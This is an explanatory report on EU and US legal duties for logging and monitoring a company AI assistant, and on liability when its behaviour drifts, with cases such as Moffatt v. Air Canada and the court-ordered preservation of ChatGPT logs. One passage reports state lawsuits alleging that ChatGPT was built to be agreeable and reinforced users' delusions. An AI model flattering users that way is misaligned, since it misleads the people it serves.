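An alarm can start a legal deadline, and an authority may later ask for records from long before the alarm. The duties depend on what the system is for, whose data it reads and where the company operates. In December 2026, data protection law is the most important law for the company assistant in the EU, because the EU has postponed the main monitoring duties in its AI Act. The US has no general federal equivalent of either law, so the duties there come from sector-specific rules and from state and city laws.

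### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its logging and monitoring duties only to high-risk systems. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. The others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the list covers education, employment, policing, migration, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement, and systems that profile people cannot be exempt.

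An assistant that tells employees how much leave the handbook allows is probably not high-risk, but one meant to help managers decide promotions would be, because Annex III includes decisions on promotion and dismissal. If managers begin to ask the leave assistant which of their staff deserve promotion, and the company adopts this as an intended use, Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company could detect these new questions early by counting the topics in live traffic.

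Under the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds its own assistant around a hosted model is normally both provider and deployer of that assistant.

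As the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that supplies the hosted model already has separate duties. It must keep documentation up to date for businesses that build on the model and, for the most powerful models, report serious incidents. Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The duties do not include an express requirement to warn customers whenever a model's behaviour changes.

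### When the high-risk duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on classification, logging and deployers' monitoring to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed.

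Sources disagree about when two other duties start, the provider's monitoring after release (Article 72) and the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73). The Digital Omnibus explicitly postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore gives 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same date and describes the change as bringing the duties forward for some regulated products. Latvijas Banka instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting.

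The wording supports the August 2026 date, but under the rest of the law these articles would have little effect before December 2027. Article 72 requires providers to check that high-risk systems meet requirements that do not yet apply, and the definition of those systems does not yet apply either. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly from then on. Every system in use today would be in that group. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to separate rules, and the equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 for machinery are due by August 2028, to match the dates for other high-risk systems. The later dates therefore seem the better reading. A provider that wants to be safe can draft its monitoring plan and incident procedure now, since it will need both anyway.

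Configuration records are useful for claiming the exemption for older systems. Suppose the company puts a promotion tool into service in March 2027 and replaces its underlying model in January 2028. Whether the high-risk rules then apply depends on whether the replacement was a significant change in design. To argue that it was not, the company needs a record of the model, prompt, tools and data sources as they stood on 2 December 2027, along with test results from before and after the replacement. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

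### Automatic logs

The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, with one page for each article. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
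- supporting the provider's monitoring after release
- supporting the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers must work out which events are relevant. It would be hard to tell from a log without document versions or permission decisions that a promotion tool had started to read medical files, so the access log described earlier would be a reasonable way to meet the duty.

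*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a good log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. That is a sound reason to log when a manager overrules the tool. Its reading of the law, however, goes further than the text of Article 12, which does not mention roles or delegation.

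Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. Article 19 sets the period at six months or more, depending on the system's purpose, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is a short period for tracing slow drift. In the earlier example, twelve small changes lowered accuracy by six points in a year. If a company kept logs for only six months and noticed the decline at the end of that year, it would have lost the logs from around the first six changes. Data protection law may require companies to delete some logs even sooner.

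### What deployers must monitor

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely determines what the deployer has to watch. The deployer must run a monthly test on 600 items if the instructions call for one, but the duty is vague if they only advise users to "check outputs regularly".

Two discoveries oblige the deployer to act:

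- **A risk.** If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
- **A serious incident.** The deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer itself.

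The duty to suspend is another reason to give the person who receives the alarms the authority to do so. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove they have done so. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The article adds that many medium-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

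Banks, insurers and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

### What providers must monitor

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and where relevant the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets this out in a monitoring plan, part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 155* mentions the risks from systems that continue to "learn" in use, which for a hosted assistant would apply mainly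 to its memory.

The only standard Article 72 sets for the quality of monitoring is that it must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It does not specify a sample size, false alarm rate, test interval or size of decline that requires action. The closest thing to a baseline is in Article 15, which requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. If a provider declares 90% accuracy, its monitoring should be able to detect a meaningful fall below that level. As calculated earlier, a test with 100 items in each period would detect a fall to 87% only about one time in ten. Article 72 does not forbid such a test, but a provider would struggle to explain how anyone could use it to judge continuing compliance.

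The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin to apply. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the Digital Omnibus made it voluntary so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

### Serious incidents

A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Behavioural drift that lowers one ethnic group's scores in a recruitment tool could fall into the last category, as could some privacy failures. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and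 privacy violations as examples in financial services, where the AI Act requires an additional report only for incidents involving fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline runs from awareness of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
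|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are short compared with the investigations described earlier, some of which took weeks. A provider may therefore send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suspending the system and testing a copy do not require this notice, but undoing prompt changes one by one in the live system does. The provider should save the full configuration before it begins such experiments.

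The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for public consultation on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It gave August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty, which the Digital Omnibus later changed.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

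A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a modification becomes the system's provider. Like the logging duty, these rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

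Applied to the changes described at the start, the definition would probably work out like this:

| Change to a promotion tool | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt, with the same test results | Probably not |
| Monthly update of the handbook, described in the original assessment | No, if the results stay within the limits described there |
| New model version that lowers accuracy below the declared level | Probably |
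| Managers also use the tool to choose whom to dismiss | Probably, because the purpose has changed |
| Model supplier silently changes numerical precision | Only if it affects compliance, which a test has to show |

The definition does not depend on who made the change or whether anyone announced it. It refers to "a change", so it is unclear how it applies to a series of small ones. Testing each version against the one originally assessed would show their combined effect. If a provider describes expected updates and their limits in the first assessment, updates within those limits do not need a new assessment.

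### Personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act expressly leaves it intact. The GDPR applies whatever an AI system's risk class. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and to a lesser extent processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. An employer is the controller of its personnel files. A company that hosts a model for the employer is usually a processor if it handles those files only on the employer's instructions.

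None of the GDPR's basic principles requires an attacker before a company can be in breach. Ordinary data-use drift is enough:

| Change in the assistant's data use | Rule it may breach |
|---|---|
| Reviews written to assess staff now feed answers to colleagues' questions about job grades | Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
| A new search setting adds personnel files to questions that the handbook answers | Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) |
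| Memory repeats an employee's old salary after a pay rise | Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) |
| Memory keeps details that HR has deleted from the personnel system | Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) |
| An administrator opens the folder of reviews to all staff | Security, Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 |
| A new tool sends names to a supplier missing from the company's register | Records of processing, Article 30 |

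Purpose limitation forbids only those new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. To judge compatibility, the controller has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. The controller could easily justify using the leave records to answer an employee's question about her own leave, but would find it very hard to defend using performance reviews to answer her colleagues' questions.

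The accountability principle in Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows these rules. An access log that separates reads by user, topic and source is good evidence. Article 30 also requires a register of why the company processes data, which kinds it holds, who receives them and, where possible, when it deletes them, though some smaller organisations are exempt. The register does not list individual reads, but comparing it every month with the sources in the access log would reveal any source that nobody had registered.

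Article 32 comes closest to a monitoring duty. It requires security measures that suit the risk and include, as appropriate, a process for regularly testing how well they work, but it does not define "regularly". For the assistant, these tests could include the marker records and the questions from ordinary accounts about an invented employee's salary.

#### A breach without an attacker

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can be accidental, so a mistaken permission can cause one just as a theft can. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor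 must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. The controller must document every breach, including those it does not report.

In the personnel-file example, 35 requests from staff outside HR retrieved performance reviews in one week. If even one answer revealed a colleague's review, the assistant made an unauthorised disclosure. The open folder may also be a breach, because any employee could have read the files directly. If the reviews had only entered the prompt, under a valid contract with the model's host, and no unauthorised person could have seen them, the company would probably have broken the minimisation rule without having a reportable breach. The access log and stored answers allow the company to tell these cases apart.

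The time limit starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which European data protection authorities take to mean being reasonably certain that it has occurred. If the alarm goes off on Monday and the investigator confirms the disclosure on Tuesday at 10:00, the company has until Friday at 10:00. It cannot postpone awareness by leaving the alarm unread, because the authorities expect a prompt investigation. The company should record the times of both the alarm and the confirmation.

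Microsoft's Copilot error is a harder case, because the summaries disclosed nothing new to anyone. But a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and a customer's policy that blocks Copilot from using labelled emails looks like such an instruction. The contract determines whether it legally counts as one.

#### Reviewing the impact assessment

The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Article 35(11) requires a review where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. It sets no fixed interval, so the controller needs a way to notice when the risk changes. Reasonable triggers for reviewing the assistant include its first read of a new folder, wider permissions, a new tool or a different model host. An unexplained rise in reads of sensitive files should also lead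 to a review. Once the AI Act's deployer duties apply, deployers of high-risk systems must use the provider's information in this assessment.

Monitoring can require sensitive data, for example to check whether a tool has begun to treat ethnic groups differently. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, they document access, and no other party receives or can access the data. A company that sent the data to a hosted model grader could break that last condition. The article does not require companies to run such tests.

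### Health data in the United States

HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, protects patient information. It binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. A company that hosts a model and processes a hospital's patient records is normally such a contractor. HIPAA does not cover the files an organisation keeps on its staff as their employer.

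The audit controls standard in section 164.312(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient information. Another section requires regular review of audit logs and access reports. The rule also requires periodic security evaluations, including after operational changes, so connecting an assistant to patient records should prompt one. These duties apply now, but the rule does not specify which fields to log, how often to review the logs or what counts as suspicious.

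Organisations must keep the documentation required by the Security Rule for six years. The rule does not clearly extend this requirement to every raw log entry. An organisation that deletes old entries should at least keep the reports of its reviews.

HIPAA also limits most uses of patient data to the minimum necessary, with exceptions such as disclosures to a doctor for treatment. If a hospital's AI billing assistant starts reading full clinical notes to answer questions about invoices, the hospital may be breaking this rule even if every answer is correct and every user is a member of staff. An impermissible use counts as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that it compromised the data, or a narrow exception applies, such as the one for some unintentional access by staff acting in good faith. The organisation must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay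 and within 60 days of discovering a breach.

### US banks

American banks used supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 to organise their checks on models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The new guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn, including a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

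The new guidance therefore does not cover a language model assistant, but it does cover a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, even if a language model then explains the score to the customer. The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that bankers have to resolve many questions about agentic AI themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

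The bulletin withdraws only the documents it names, so other duties remain. Federal standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act require banks to protect customer information and regularly test their main security controls. A separate rule gives a bank 36 hours to tell its regulator about the most serious computer-security incidents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. If a language model drafts the refusal letters and begins to give vague or wrong reasons, the bank may break that law, even though no guidance required it to test the model for drift.

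### State and city laws

A few state and local rules create evidence duties more directly:

- **California, employment.** Since 1 October 2025, state regulations have required employers to keep data from automated systems used in employment decisions for four years.
- **California, frontier models.** Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. The duty concerns catastrophic risks, so an ordinary decline in answers would not trigger it.
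- **Texas.** A law in effect since January 2026 lets the attorney general, when investigating a complaint, demand a description of how a company monitors an AI system after deployment. It does not prescribe any monitoring.
- **New York City.** An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. A yearly audit could miss a change that comes the following month.

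State laws can change before they take effect, so a company should check the current text. Colorado's legislature, for instance, postponed the state's broad 2024 AI law.

### Matching duties to evidence

Most of these laws specify who must act, and sometimes how fast, but let the company choose how to monitor. The company should therefore record its measures, thresholds and test intervals, with its reasons for choosing them, before an incident occurs. A written calculation showing that a monthly test can detect a three-point fall is much better evidence of proportionate monitoring than a chart that doesn't state the test's statistical power.

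| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies in December 2026? | Test or log that would evidence it | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs | Providers of high-risk systems | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | A planted document whose read appears in every relevant log | Fields, except for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: keeping logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No; same dates | Successful retrieval of a six-month-old record | How much longer than six months |
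| AI Act, Article 26: monitoring in use | Deployers of high-risk systems | No; same dates | Results of the tests named in the instructions; a record of alarms and responses | Method, if the instructions name none |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring after release | Providers of high-risk systems | Disputed; probably the same dates in practice | Monitoring plan, fixed baseline, repeated tests with stated power | Method, sample size, threshold and interval |
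| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | Providers; deployers that cannot reach the provider | Disputed; probably the same dates in practice | Times of alarm, confirmation and report; saved configuration | When a causal link is reasonably likely |
| AI Act: substantial modification | Providers, and anyone who makes such a change | No; same dates | Configuration history, endpoint checks, comparison with the assessed version | How large an effect on compliance matters |
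| GDPR, Article 5: purpose and minimisation | Controllers | Yes | Access log by topic, role and source; tests with invented records outside the task | How much data is necessary |
| GDPR, Article 30: records of processing | Controllers and processors, with exemptions | Yes | Register compared with the sources in the access log | How often to update it |
| GDPR, Article 32: security | Controllers and processors | Yes | Permission tests and marker records | How often to test |
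| GDPR, Article 33: breach notification | Controllers; processors must inform them | Yes | Breach register with times; log of the people and files affected | How to judge the risk |
| GDPR, Article 35(11): review of the impact assessment | Controllers | Yes | Dated review after a new source, permission, tool or host | How large a change in risk matters |
| HIPAA: audit controls and log review | Health organisations and their contractors | Yes | Complete access log and signed review reports | Fields, interval and alarm threshold |
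| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Banks, without enforceable standards | Yes, but not for generative or agentic AI | For conventional models, validation and monitoring reports | Nearly everything |
| California employment regulations | Employers using automated systems in employment decisions | Yes | Retrieval of decision data up to four years old | Whether and how to test for drift |

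## Liability after a change, and the legal risks of keeping logs

A company can meet every monitoring duty and still have to compensate someone its assistant has harmed. Many claims depend on what the system did to one person on one day, so a good test result at launch is weak evidence about an answer the system gave fourteen months later. Logs and repeated tests can show which version answered and whether anyone already knew of a fault. An opposing party in a lawsuit can also demand those records and use them against the company.

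### Misstatements to customers

The best-known decision about a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's online small-claims court, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada would not refund the difference. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

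The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that:

- the company owed him a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- he reasonably relied on it
- his reliance caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplies it, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part, so that defence failed. Rivers awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two of his additions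 are each $10 out. On his own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

The case was not about drift, and the tribunal did not discuss whether the chatbot had ever given the right answer. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind the courts. But the same five points would apply to a chatbot that was right at launch and wrong a year later. Its statement would still be untrue, and the parties would then argue about negligence, meaning whether the company took reasonable care to keep the chatbot's answers accurate.

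An airline that tests the bereavement question every week, finds the error after four days and corrects it has a fair argument that it took reasonable care. The argument is much weaker if the airline tested the question only once, at launch, and has changed the model twice since then. A company is in the worst position if its test raised an alarm and nobody followed it up. It also matters whether the company already knew about the error, so a customer who received the same wrong answer after Air Canada's email of February 2023 would have had a stronger case than Moffatt.

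A company can also use records to defeat a claim. A stored conversation might show that the chatbot gave the correct rule, or that the customer bought the ticket before asking. Without it, the company may have no evidence to counter the customer's screenshot. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, which means inferring that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline.

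### Discrimination

Under US federal employment law, an applicant can bring a claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. She must show that a particular practice, such as the use of a screening tool, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally useful and less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, and shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

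Drift can create such a disadvantage in a tool that passed its bias audit, and a yearly average can hide it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every month. The tool selects 40% of the men throughout the year. It selects 38% of the women until the end of September, when the supplier replaces the model, and 28% from then on:

| Period | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 38% | 40% | 0.95 |
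| October to December | 28% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Whole year | 35.5% | 40% | 0.89 |

A long-used American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The ratio for the whole year meets that threshold, but the ratio for the last three months falls below it. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in those months only about once in 500 such periods.

Finding this requires a record of the model version and outcome for each applicant, along with enough information about group membership. An applicant could use these records to show that the new version caused the disadvantage, and the employer could use them to confine the claim to three months. If the old version predicted job performance as well as the new one and was still available, the applicant can offer it as the less discriminatory alternative.

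It is harder to base a claim of intentional discrimination on drift, because nobody chose the change for its effect on women. If an employer saw the table in January and kept the tool, that would not prove it intended to discriminate, but the employer would have to explain its reasons under oath.

### Unfair or deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove intent in either case. Consumers cannot sue under the federal statute, but many state laws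 let them bring similar claims.

Drift can make a company's public promises false. Suppose a health insurer's website says, "Our assistant never reads your medical notes." This is true at launch, but eight months later an administrator widens a permission, and the assistant starts retrieving notes when customers ask about bills. The promise is now deceptive, and an access log would show the day this began. The insurer therefore needs to keep a dated copy of every public promise and have someone compare these promises with the log. A log that shows no reads of medical notes is good evidence for the insurer only if tests with planted records show that the log would have recorded such reads.

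On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It sought records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The incidents behind the inquiry mostly concern unreleased models, and a subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding. But an investigator who has both the marketing materials and the incident records can compare what a company promised with what happened.

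Eight state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it focuses on safety and has built protections for younger users. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, a fault that misled 120 people before it was repaired would cost $1.2 million. Detecting the fault early would then be worth far more than the staff time it saves.

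As reported, these suits challenge how OpenAI designed and described its product, and do not depend on a change after launch. Like *Moffatt*, they leave open how a court would treat a system that was sound when approved but later got worse.

### Breach of contract

A business customer usually has to prove less than Moffatt did. It must show that the contract contained a promise, that the supplier broke it and that the breach caused a loss, but in most cases it doesn't have to show that the supplier was careless. A supplier that promised 90% accuracy is therefore usually liable if accuracy falls to 85%, even if it monitored the system well and the model's host caused the fall.

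The dispute is then likely to be about measurement. Suppose the client tests 100 questions and 88 answers are right. A system whose true accuracy is 90% would score 88 or lower about three times in ten, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy is below 90%. The client may also have marked answers more strictly than the supplier did. A workable promise specifies the question set, the marking rule, the number of questions and the margin that counts as a breach. If the contract only promises that the assistant will "remain accurate", these points are left for expert witnesses to argue over.

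Stored test results from before and after a decline in performance are the best evidence for both sides. They help the client prove a breach, and a supplier can use them to show, for example, that the decline began when the client loaded a faulty handbook into the index.

#### Passing the loss to the model provider

A supplier that has to pay its client will want to recover the money from the company that hosts the model, but standard terms make this difficult. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers allows OpenAI to update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces" their functionality, OpenAI notifies the customer by email, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, which takes thirty days' written notice. The termination clause was still in the version dated 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas,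 an archive of companies' terms, captured in August under the title *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Five business days is a short time to judge a model, since the CUSUM chart described earlier takes 12 days on average to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 6%. A company that wants to use this right needs a full set of test questions ready to run on the day the email arrives. The right also seems to depend on OpenAI sending that email, and OpenAI might never consider a small loss of accuracy a material reduction. Leaving can also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due as soon as the agreement ends unless the customer terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether a reduced service counts as cause.

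OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with its documentation, and otherwise supplies them as is. An endpoint check can prove that the model changed, but to prove a breach of this warranty, the customer has to find a statement in the documentation that is no longer true. The documentation gives no performance figure for questions about parental leave. The customer is solely responsible for evaluating whether the output is accurate enough for the customer's purpose, and must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the customer's application.

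Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers, which differ from its standard public terms, contain a weaker promise about quality. Anthropic warrants that it developed its services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with the model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. A customer who showed that the model had fallen below its model card would still face the argument that "intended" describes Anthropic's aim and does not guarantee performance. Anthropic also promises that overall security will not materially decrease, but disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate. Customers must tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This notice would make it harder for a claimant such as Moffatt to show reasonable reliance, although a tribunal that refused to make customers check a second web page might give it little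 weight.

Both sets of terms exclude lost profits and, with exceptions, limit what the customer can recover to about a year's fees. A supplier that paid $20,000 for model access in the past year and owes its client $300,000 would bear at least $280,000 itself. OpenAI's agreement also requires binding arbitration of disputes, which is usually private, so courts may publish few decisions on whether an update broke the warranty.

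#### Version support and audits

Providers can shorten the notice they give before retiring a model because it is a policy, not a contract term. Anthropic now gives 60 days, whereas an older copy of its page stated at least six months. OpenAI normally gives six months, but only three for specialised variants, and can give as little as two weeks for previews. According to *Model retirements*, Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch but reserves the right to retire the model earlier over security or compliance problems.

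The audit rights in these terms would not help anyone trace drift. Once a year, OpenAI's customers can request the latest independent audit report, which covers security policies and controls. Anthropic offers similar reports, such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period. Neither kind of report gives a customer the right to inspect the serving system or find out which weights answered a particular past request.

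A customer with bargaining power should ask for four additions:

- notice of changes to the serving system as well as to the weights
- overlap between old and new versions, long enough to test both
- written permission to run automated checks
- a right to leave without further payment if an agreed test falls by an agreed amount

Smaller customers will seldom get these, which makes their own records more important.

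### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can order a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, as happened in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. The plaintiffs wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting conversations, and within days magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT logs, including deleted and temporary chats.

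*NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) dates that order to 13 May 2025 and notes that it conflicted with OpenAI's practice of deleting unsaved chats after 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to abandon privacy norms its users relied on. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. A company that promises to delete users' chats should therefore tell them that a court can override the promise.

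The duty to keep new chats lasted about four and a half months. In October the two sides agreed that OpenAI could resume deleting chats from 26 September onward, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of certain agreed accounts.

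By then the argument had moved to who could read the logs. The *Times* had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million, saying it would take about 12 weeks to anonymise them (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025)). OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample because, it said, 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. It proposed to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those.

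Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. OpenAI had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted who could see the logs, and she found that the company had not shown how they would still endanger users' privacy (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein upheld her rulings, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

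The *Times* case was about copyright, and few deployers hold anything like 20 million conversations, but a court could apply the same reasoning to logs from a company's assistant. An employee who sues over a refused promotion could ask for every conversation in which managers discussed promotions, and a privacy objection might not stop her. Removing names protects the people in the logs more than the company, because it made disclosure more acceptable to the court in the *Times* case.

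### What else the logs can reveal

People in the EU can ask for data about themselves without going to court. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to learn when and why staff had consulted his data. He was not normally entitled to learn which employees had consulted it. Someone whose personnel file the assistant has read could make the same request, and a company that never recorded why the assistant read the file would struggle to answer.

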